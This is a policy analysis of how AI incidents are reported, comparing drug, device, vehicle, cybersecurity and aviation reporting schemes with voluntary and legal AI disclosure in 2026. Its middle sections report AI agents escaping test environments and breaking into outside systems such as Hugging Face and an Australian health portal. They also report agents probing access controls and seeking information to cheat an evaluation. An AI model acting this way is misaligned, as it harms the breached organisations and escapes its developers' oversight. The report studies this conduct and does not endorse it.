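In many countries, doctors' reporting of suspected drug side effects is voluntary, and they don't report most of them. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reactions reported with the number found by other means. In the median study, about 6% of reactions were reported, compared with an estimated 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife.

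Some of the gap comes from uncertainty about causes rather than secrecy. When a patient on five drugs develops a rash, for example, the doctor may be unable to tell which drug caused it, or whether any of them did. AI developers will have the same problem when a person who used a chatbot comes to harm. Legal risk also seems to account for some of the gap. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though their answers may overstate what they would actually do.

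In the US, makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

One analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database are ones the law requires manufacturers to file. This shows how much the agency depends on mandatory reporting, but not what share of malfunctions manufacturers report.

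A practical reason to put the reporting duty on companies is that customers complain to them. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A regulator that relied on complaints from the public would miss most of what companies already knew.

Companies can weaken a reporting duty without openly breaking it. Wei and Heim note that product manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public. Firms that expect to be sued may also write less down, which leaves them with less to report.

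### Automated vehicles

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has ordered named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems. The order is the closest of these examples to an AI incident law, because it covers software that makes decisions and a fairly small group of developers. Companies generally have to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if nobody has established that the software was at fault.

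The regulator loosened the order in 2025. It gave companies five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, and it stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only listed consequence was that a car needed towing. This spares companies paperwork on minor collisions, but it makes the figures before and after the change hard to compare. A fall in reported crashes in late 2025 might reflect the looser reporting rules rather than safer roads.

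Comparing companies is even harder. The regulator publishes the crash reports but warns that the totals aren't adjusted for how far each company's cars drive and that some companies learn of crashes much more easily than others.

Suppose company A's cars drive 50 million miles and crash 100 times, while company B's drive 5 million miles and crash 20 times. A has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate, at 2 per million miles compared with B's 4. Suppose also that A's cars send back data after every crash, while B hears about only half of its crashes. B then reports 10 crashes, its apparent rate falls to 2, and the two companies look equally safe. If B heard about only a quarter of its crashes, it would look twice as safe as A.

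To compare AI developers, an authority would need an equivalent of miles driven, perhaps the number of tasks their models carried out, and an idea of how closely each developer monitors its models. It would also have very few events to compare. If serious incidents happen independently and a developer averages four a year, it will have two or fewer in about 24% of years by chance, so a halving of its reported incidents from one year to the next would be weak evidence that it had become safer.

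### Cybersecurity

The United States has tried protected voluntary sharing on a large scale in cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies several protections when they share information about threats. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability, an exemption from freedom of information requests, and a guarantee that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege. Before the law, private organisations had no readily available way to share such information, according to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

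In 2016 the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. Participants exchange "indicators", which are machine-readable signs of an attack, and defensive measures. The agency's parent department has an inspector general, whose audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these figures:

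| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in the service fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators collapsed in 2022 because a federal participant that had shared about 9 million of them stopped sharing. Volume recovered in 2024, mostly because a cybersecurity platform joined that March and passed on indicators from its own customers. That platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Volume was therefore a misleading measure of the service's health, since it recovered even though the service had fewer participants than in 2022.

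The 2015 law was in force throughout this decline, so legal protection was not enough to keep participants. The inspector general blames poor outreach by the agency. The product may also have been weak. DHS OIG (2022) found that the agency had made limited progress in improving information quality even while membership was growing. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*, inspectors general also identified the service's single "all-inclusive feed" as a barrier. Hospitals and power companies, for example, presumably need different warnings.

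Only 10 of the 135 participants the inspector general approached gave their views. Those 10 found the service useful, but participants who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer. The service costs an average of $1 million a month to run, which came to about $114,000 per participant for the whole of 2024.

The law's protections lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived them that November in the bill that ended a government shutdown, and officials and industry executives worried that the government had been receiving less information in the meantime, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A further extension ran to September 30, 2026. A note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), warned that repeated short renewals and lapses made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the law.

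A stopgap keeps the cyber threat-sharing law's protections in place until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Although the dispute has little to do with whether sharing works, companies deciding whether to share sensitive information still have to plan for the chance that the protections will expire.

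Mandatory reporting has also moved slowly. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, organisations in critical sectors will have to report major incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties need a detailed rule before they take effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed one in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

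Some of the delay comes from trying to avoid a 46th overlapping requirement. Many comments on the draft asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). More than four years after Congress voted for a mandate, critical infrastructure companies still had no duty to report under it.

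State data breach laws provide better evidence of the effects of mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. States that closed a loophole for encrypted data saw a 13.1% drop in complaints about data breaches. These results are unusually useful because they measure harm to the public rather than the number of reports. Companies probably took more care once they knew they would have to disclose breaches. The study doesn't show whether a good voluntary scheme would have had the same effect.

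### Duties for disasters, protection for near misses

Wei and Heim studied nine industries, ranging from nuclear power to pesticides and dams, and found that legal duties to report generally apply to severe harm, while schemes for near misses tend to be voluntary. This division makes sense because a plane crash is hard to hide, so a duty to report one is easy to enforce. Usually only the people involved know about a near miss, so an authority has to persuade them to report it. Those reports are valuable because crashes are too rare for the industry to learn much from them. In healthcare, one estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm.

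This pattern has important exceptions. Device makers must report malfunctions that hurt nobody. European aviation staff must report many near misses, and American nuclear plants must report certain unplanned shutdowns even if no radiation escapes. In each case the rules describe which harmless events count, so a company can't easily argue that nothing reportable happened. Mandatory near-miss reporting can evidently work where people know what a near miss looks like, but the AI industry has had much less time to learn this.

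Protection doesn't guarantee that anyone will report, either. The US rail regulator modelled its close-call scheme on the aviation system and had NASA run it, but very few railroads joined, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Railroad workers can use the scheme only if their employer takes part, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's agreement. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing its system, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist at AI companies.

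The sample of nine industries also favors successful systems, because Wei and Heim chose industries with "robust" reporting regimes. The study is therefore better at describing what lasting systems have in common than at showing what makes a system last. Schemes that failed early probably promised confidentiality too. Rail and cybersecurity are useful cases partly because their voluntary schemes struggled publicly and auditors counted their members.

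The number of participants also matters. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, 4,695 of them from airline and air taxi pilots, so removing the name from one report hides its sender well. The Frontier Model Forum had six members when they signed their sharing agreement. Anyone reading an anonymous report from that group would have a one in six chance of guessing the company, and much better odds if the report described the model. One company's absence would also leave a large gap, just as the cybersecurity service lost about 9 million indicators when one participant withdrew.

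Enforcement is easier when there are few companies to oversee. The US nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country, so it doesn't depend entirely on what operators choose to report. There are fewer frontier AI developers than US nuclear power plants.

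## What voluntary disclosure revealed and missed in 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests or training. Most of what is known about these incidents comes from companies, victims, journalists and politicians who chose to talk about them, so the incidents are the best test so far of voluntary disclosure by frontier developers. They mostly show how disclosure worked when it was largely unorganised, because several current schemes began after the main cases had become public.

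### The schemes and their members

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement had been in place since March 2025. The Forum had spent a year working out its scope with members' experts and lawyers (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern". These categories include attempts to corrupt a model's training data, technical signs of an attack, and an ability to carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously (the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and *Progress Update*).

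The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit these categories well. The "threats" category covers attacks on AI models, but here OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could have told other members what it had learned about its models' hacking ability, which would count as a capability of concern. But the agreement has no category for incidents themselves, and Hugging Face isn't a member, so it had no right to the information under the agreement.

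Developers can also voluntarily brief governments on subjects such as a new capability or early findings from internal testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief. The Forum says these exchanges may be informal and shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share. That works for subjects both sides know about, but officials can't ask about an incident they have never heard of.

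The White House accord followed on September 29. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the American approach as self-regulatory. The companies agreed to four voluntary steps, which include strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The steps have no legal force yet, but the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

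An outside auditor might find an incident that a company had kept quiet about. But the auditor's report would go to the company's own board, and none of those three steps would send it to an authority, a victim or another developer. The audits have barely begun. The companies and the White House task force that oversees the accord set the first deadlines only on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors, and the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

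In October the task force demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately, but no statute or penalty backed the demand. The same month, NIST and two other federal agencies published practices that cover near misses and control incidents, but developers have no legal duty to follow them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came last, on November 9. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines.

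These schemes have quite different members. The Forum still had the same six members in June, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). Two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the White House accord, while Nvidia and SpaceX signed it but don't belong to the Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic take part in all three of the Forum, the accord and the Paris Call. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or signed the accord.

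### How four cases came to light

The table gives the dates for the four best-known cases. The dates for Australia's Medicare statistics portal come largely from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on government emails and text messages. The Google dates come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), and Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) is the source for the Anthropic case.

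| Case | Date of event | When the developer knew | Who was told first | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | July | By July 21, days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion | Nobody: Hugging Face detected it | July 16 (the breach), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's model and the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | Services Australia, by email on September 10 | September 23 | Australia's prime minister |
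| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Late July | Google, by its testing contractor | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | By July | By July | Anthropic has not named the organisations | July | Anthropic |

The public first heard from the developer in only one of the four cases, Anthropic's. In the other three, a victim, a government or a newspaper made the incident public and the developer confirmed it afterwards. Economic theory predicts something like this, since a company has more reason to admit an incident once someone else can expose it.

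Four cases are a small and biased sample, though. When an incident affects outsiders, someone other than the developer is much more likely to make it public, and it is also more likely to become well known. OpenAI itself disclosed six further incidents in September, all from training and evaluation. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose website AI agents probed in October, published its own account even though the agents had reached no private data. Developers might look better in a fuller list of cases.

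The Google case allows a rough comparison of when companies disclosed breaches. During an exercise run by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, Gemini reached the systems of three real companies. Sabin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models had been involved in similar breaches, and that an Irregular spokesperson traced the Gemini incident to the same security issues. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic made its breaches public that month. Google waited until the newspaper had the story, when it was one of the last leading developers not to have disclosed such a breach. All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so membership evidently doesn't produce a common practice on when to tell the public.

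### Ninety-six days in Australia

OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal while researching a question about spending on medicines. Australians learned of it 96 days later. The delay had three stages:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI recorded the incident | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| Before OpenAI told the agency | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| Before the public knew | September 10 to 23 | 13 |

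The first figure is a maximum and the second is a minimum, because OpenAI's security team documented the incident "by" August 12 and may have known about it slightly earlier.

More than half of the delay was therefore a failure to detect the breach. If OpenAI had promised to tell victims within three days of discovering an incident, and had kept that promise, the agency would have heard 26 days sooner, but still about eight weeks after the breach. Anthropic took about as long to notice the false homicide tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. A promise to report quickly does not shorten the time to detection unless the developer also monitors its models more closely.

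OpenAI held back for the next 29 days because it wanted to investigate and then give the Australian government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig. This reasoning has some merit, since an early report can be wrong and can send the victim looking for the wrong thing. But the extra time didn't produce a reliable account. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to passages relayed in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI may have learned more in between. If so, it could have sent a short warning in August and corrected it later, and the agency would have been no worse informed. The company conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

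The way OpenAI sent the notice caused further delay. Its email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice the email until a daily check almost 36 hours later. Its staff then spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly objected to OpenAI's use of the inbox.

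OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay over the last 13 days, because nine of them passed before the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the email. An earlier warning would not have helped much if it had sat in the same inbox. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* later called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but also found that the government's own procedures suited malicious attacks and were not designed to identify a novel incident of this kind. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

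Google and OpenAI both knew about their incidents for weeks before the public did. Google confirmed its incidents roughly seven weeks after Irregular notified it, while Albanese's announcement came six weeks after OpenAI's internal record. But Google says it contacted the affected companies, and it has not been accused, as OpenAI has, of failing to inform a victim.

### What the companies chose to tell

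Voluntary disclosure lets each company set its own threshold for what to disclose. OpenAI's review found activity on the websites of four Australian bodies: Services Australia, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI decided that the activity on the institute's website didn't meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". But OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, and near-miss schemes are supposed to collect such failed attempts. OpenAI described the case in its public statement only after the prime minister had made the wider affair public.

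Google judged that its three breaches did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). There is a case for that judgment, since Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the companies' systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*), and the victims and the other developers involved already knew. But people with no direct stake in the incident missed out on the information, such as lawmakers trying to judge how common these breaches were and other testing firms that might have been making the same mistake.

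Even a company that comes forward promptly may not disclose everything at first. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced it. On July 30, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the same models had also gained access to a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing platform. Gradual disclosure is normal in a security investigation, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is still investigating or is releasing only what it has to.

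Anthropic disclosed its three breaches itself but, as of late September, had not named the organisations affected. The organisations may have preferred to stay anonymous, and a rule that forced developers to name victims could make victims less willing to cooperate. But without names, journalists and researchers can't ask the organisations when Anthropic told them or whether they agree with its account. The tabled Australian documents show how much this can matter, because they revealed the unread email. A private company would have had no duty to release such records.

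Some claims in the disclosures are also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI said its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for an urgent review. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made a similar claim about the safeguards in its public products. Both claims may well be true, but they are about what would have happened, and OpenAI has the most to gain from them.

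METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face case. OpenAI took part voluntarily, so METR could examine what the company agreed to share but could not compel it to produce more. Such an investigation can correct errors in a company's account and draw different conclusions from the same records, but it can't establish that the company has no other relevant records. By contrast, when the EU's AI Office found that the documents companies volunteered were insufficient, it could use its legal powers to ask for more.

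### Nobody had to warn the victim

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, so the lack of a warning from OpenAI did limited damage. Services Australia, however, depended on OpenAI for a warning. Between August 12 and September 10, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government health portal, but the agency operating the portal did not. Anyone else who found the weakness in those four weeks could have used it. There is no sign that anyone did, but the agency bore that risk while OpenAI controlled the information.

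The Forum's agreement was the only one of these schemes in force at the time, and it did not help because it covers information sharing between AI developers, and Services Australia is not an AI developer. The schemes that followed would not necessarily have helped either. The accord's auditors report to a company's own board. Under the Paris Call, governments and companies promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but those alerts would not necessarily reach the particular hospital, school or agency whose system a model has entered.

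A commitment to warn victims would be a fairly small burden on developers compared with most other disclosures. The notice can be private, so it need not reveal secrets to rivals, and it can be short. The main risk to the developer is that a warned victim might sue or go public, which is probably why its lawyers would want to see the notice before it went out.

### Companies and models outside the schemes

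The Gemini case shows that a company outside the Forum can hold the most important information. Irregular is not one of the Forum's six members, yet it was the first to link a single fault in its testing to incidents at several of them. It told its clients, and each client decided separately what to tell others. A scheme limited to developers can't collect what contractors know unless the developers pass it on. One of Sabin's sources also said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards beforehand, which left them with different expectations of how the tests would run.

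Because xAI is not a member of the Forum, the Forum's agreement would give it neither a channel nor a duty to warn other developers if it discovered a dangerous weakness that their models might share. Nor does the agreement give members a channel or duty to warn xAI, and the same gaps exist for every Chinese developer. Members of a voluntary scheme can only try to persuade other developers to join, and they may not want to admit a company they don't trust.

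Incident reporting is even harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, because the developer keeps no record of what each copy does. Hugging Face could not identify the model in its case from its own records, and it learned the answer because OpenAI had records and came forward. If a stranger had been running a downloaded model, the only other record of the attack might have been the stranger's, and the model's developer could have had nothing to report even if it had joined every reporting scheme.

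The same gap exists for agents that independent users build and run. A developer that sells access to its model can at least see the requests an agent sends, but may not recognize that a normal-looking request is part of a break-in. The person running the agent might know more, but no scheme described above includes such individuals as members. A legal duty to report would not fix this either, since developers can't report incidents they don't know about.

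### What voluntary disclosure did well

Companies voluntarily disclosed a great deal of information in 2026, some of it embarrassing to them. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident is more than 30 pages long and covers the testing environment, the order of events, OpenAI's initial response, lessons for security and alignment, and planned changes to its systems. No law required a public report of that kind. California's official form, by comparison, asks for a short plain description.

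The report also describes events that outsiders were unlikely to discover. In May, agents in OpenAI's test environment began communicating with one another in ways the company didn't expect, and in early July they caused an outage in one of its internal systems. These look like warning signs of what followed. Publishing them could lead readers to ask why OpenAI had not acted sooner, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have left them out.

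One disclosure also led to others. After the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI searched its earlier training and evaluation activity for other organisations its models had affected. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age, and uncovered the Australian cases. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI and might otherwise never have learned of it. This case best shows why OpenAI's delay mattered, but it also shows the value of its cooperation, because even an inspector with full legal powers would have needed OpenAI's staff and records to do the same search.

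The companies were also fairly open afterwards. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, OpenAI apologised, acknowledged that its handling had been poor and set out what it would change. It said it had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said that his company saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026). Companies that expect to face each other in court are usually more guarded, so a more adversarial system might have produced shorter statements from both.

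The timing weakens this evidence, however. OpenAI's most detailed accounts came after Hugging Face and the Australian prime minister had already made the incidents public. They show that a developer can be candid about an incident people already know about, which is easier than disclosing one nobody suspects. The six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September are better evidence of willingness to disclose unsuspected incidents, because they arose during training and evaluation. But the company published them during a summer of intense scrutiny, and it isn't clear that it would have done so in a quieter year.

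### Counting the incidents that stayed hidden

Nobody knows what share of incidents these disclosures represent. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't see, and one of their methods shows what researchers would need. It compares two independent lists. Suppose developers disclose 20 incidents, outsiders separately discover 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The developers have then disclosed half of the incidents that outsiders found. If they disclosed half of all incidents, the total is:

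20 × 10 / 5 = 40

The two lists together contain 25 different incidents, so about 15 remain hidden.

The method fails if one list influences the other. Suppose the developers' list still has 20 incidents, but now includes three that they admitted only because the outsiders had published them. The overlap rises to 8, and the estimated total falls to 20 × 10 / 8 = 25. The two lists now contain 22 different incidents, so only 3 seem to be hidden. Admissions made under pressure therefore lower the estimate and make the developers look more forthcoming than they are.

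That is close to what happened in 2026. OpenAI confirmed its role at Hugging Face after the victim had spoken, and Google confirmed the Gemini breaches after a newspaper had reported them. Many incidents inside a company could also never appear on an outsider's list. To produce a second list that covers them, someone independent would have to search a sample of each developer's records without first asking which incidents the developer knew about. The accord's auditors could do this if their contracts allowed it and they published the totals.

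## Legal duties to report AI incidents and their thresholds

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two laws already required frontier developers to report some incidents. A California official concluded that the breach fell below the reporting threshold in the state's SB 53, while in Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. The laws treat the breach differently mainly because California's duty covers little besides death, injury and very large financial damage, while the European definition is broader and vaguer.

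### Who must report what

The California entries in this table come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA. The Code of Practice's deadlines and the wording of the European duty come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. The maximum European fine comes from *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU Code of Practice |
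|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones | Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The same |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same |
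| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None of its own |

California's SB 53 penalizes only large frontier developers for failing to report incidents. A company that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year has the same duty to report but faces no fine under the law for ignoring it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

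The European maximum is far higher, at 3% of turnover, or €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in turnover. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, the expected fine is up to €30 million, compared with $100,000 in California.

Article 55 sets no fixed deadline. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty with no stated period has no point at which a company can breach it. That goes a little too far, since a year of silence would surely count as undue delay, but an authority would find it much harder to prove that three weeks was too long. The Code of Practice fills this gap for developers that sign it:

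| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights under EU law | 15 days |

The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the victims and the model involved. A developer can say what it doesn't yet know and still file on time, so wanting to give a full account, which was OpenAI's reason for holding back in Australia, would not justify missing a deadline under the Code. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The final report must explain the root cause and describe any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, including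 data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about near misses from these reports, but only after a serious incident.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code also requires signatories to watch for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* notes that the Commission published a reporting form in November 2025. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker than a safe harbour because it doesn't limit how anyone may use the facts in the report.

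From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Ziosi describes both frameworks as similar to California's SB 53 and inspired by it. Their deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, but this helps only with incidents that meet the reporting threshold. If a state defines those incidents as California does, its developers could still choose not to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

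### California's definition applied to Hugging Face

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents under SB 53:

1. Tampering with a frontier model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training), stealing them or getting into them without permission, where this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real.
3. Loss of control over a frontier model, where this causes death or bodily injury.
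4. A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit the first category. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories, according to Faisal, but there are no reports that they took a frontier model's weights or that anyone was hurt.

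The second category depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which has two parts. The model must do one of several dangerous things, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. There must also be a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The breach fits the first part well but fell far short of the scale required by the second. A fall in a company's share price wouldn't count toward the $1 billion, because the law excludes losses in the value of equity.

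The third category is the closest match. OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked another company, which most people would call a loss of control, although SB 53 doesn't define the phrase. But the breach falls outside this category because it injured nobody.

Lawmakers added that condition late. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explainer, attributes the words "death or bodily injury" in the first and third categories to new amendments. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes amendments limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Without this change, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach.

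The fourth category is the only one that requires no harm, and it arguably applies. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. But escaping a test environment does not necessarily amount to deceiving the developer, and the incident would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Less than a month later, OpenAI said that an upcoming model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, which suggests that the risk had risen, though not necessarily that the breach demonstrated it.

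The definition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer loses control of a model and expects it to hurt someone within hours, the event isn't a critical safety incident until someone is hurt, unless it involves deception of the kind in the fourth category. The 24-hour rule may therefore not apply until after the first injury.

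Cal OES might still learn about lesser events in other ways. Large frontier developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A thorough assessment after July would presumably cover models that had escaped a test, but the law doesn't require the summaries to list incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. This protection applies even if nobody has been hurt.

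From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the report includes very few incidents, that will be weak evidence that models rarely escape their developers' control, since most escapes would not count as critical safety incidents.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has criticised its narrow threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and later signed the narrower SB 53. Wiener considers this a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The main purpose of SB 53 is to gather evidence for later laws, so lawmakers would presumably want evidence about the Hugging Face breach, even if, as a defender of the threshold could argue, it did limited damage and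 the public learned about it anyway. Ziosi says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### The European definition applied to the same breach

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
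- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face breach doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions. It killed nobody, and although Hugging Face is important to AI developers, it is not clearly critical infrastructure. The disruption was also reversible, because the company could rebuild the affected machines. The fundamental rights condition might apply if the agents reached personal data about people in the EU, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Copying private code and forcing a company to rebuild its machines could count as harm to property, but whether that harm was "serious" is debatable. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

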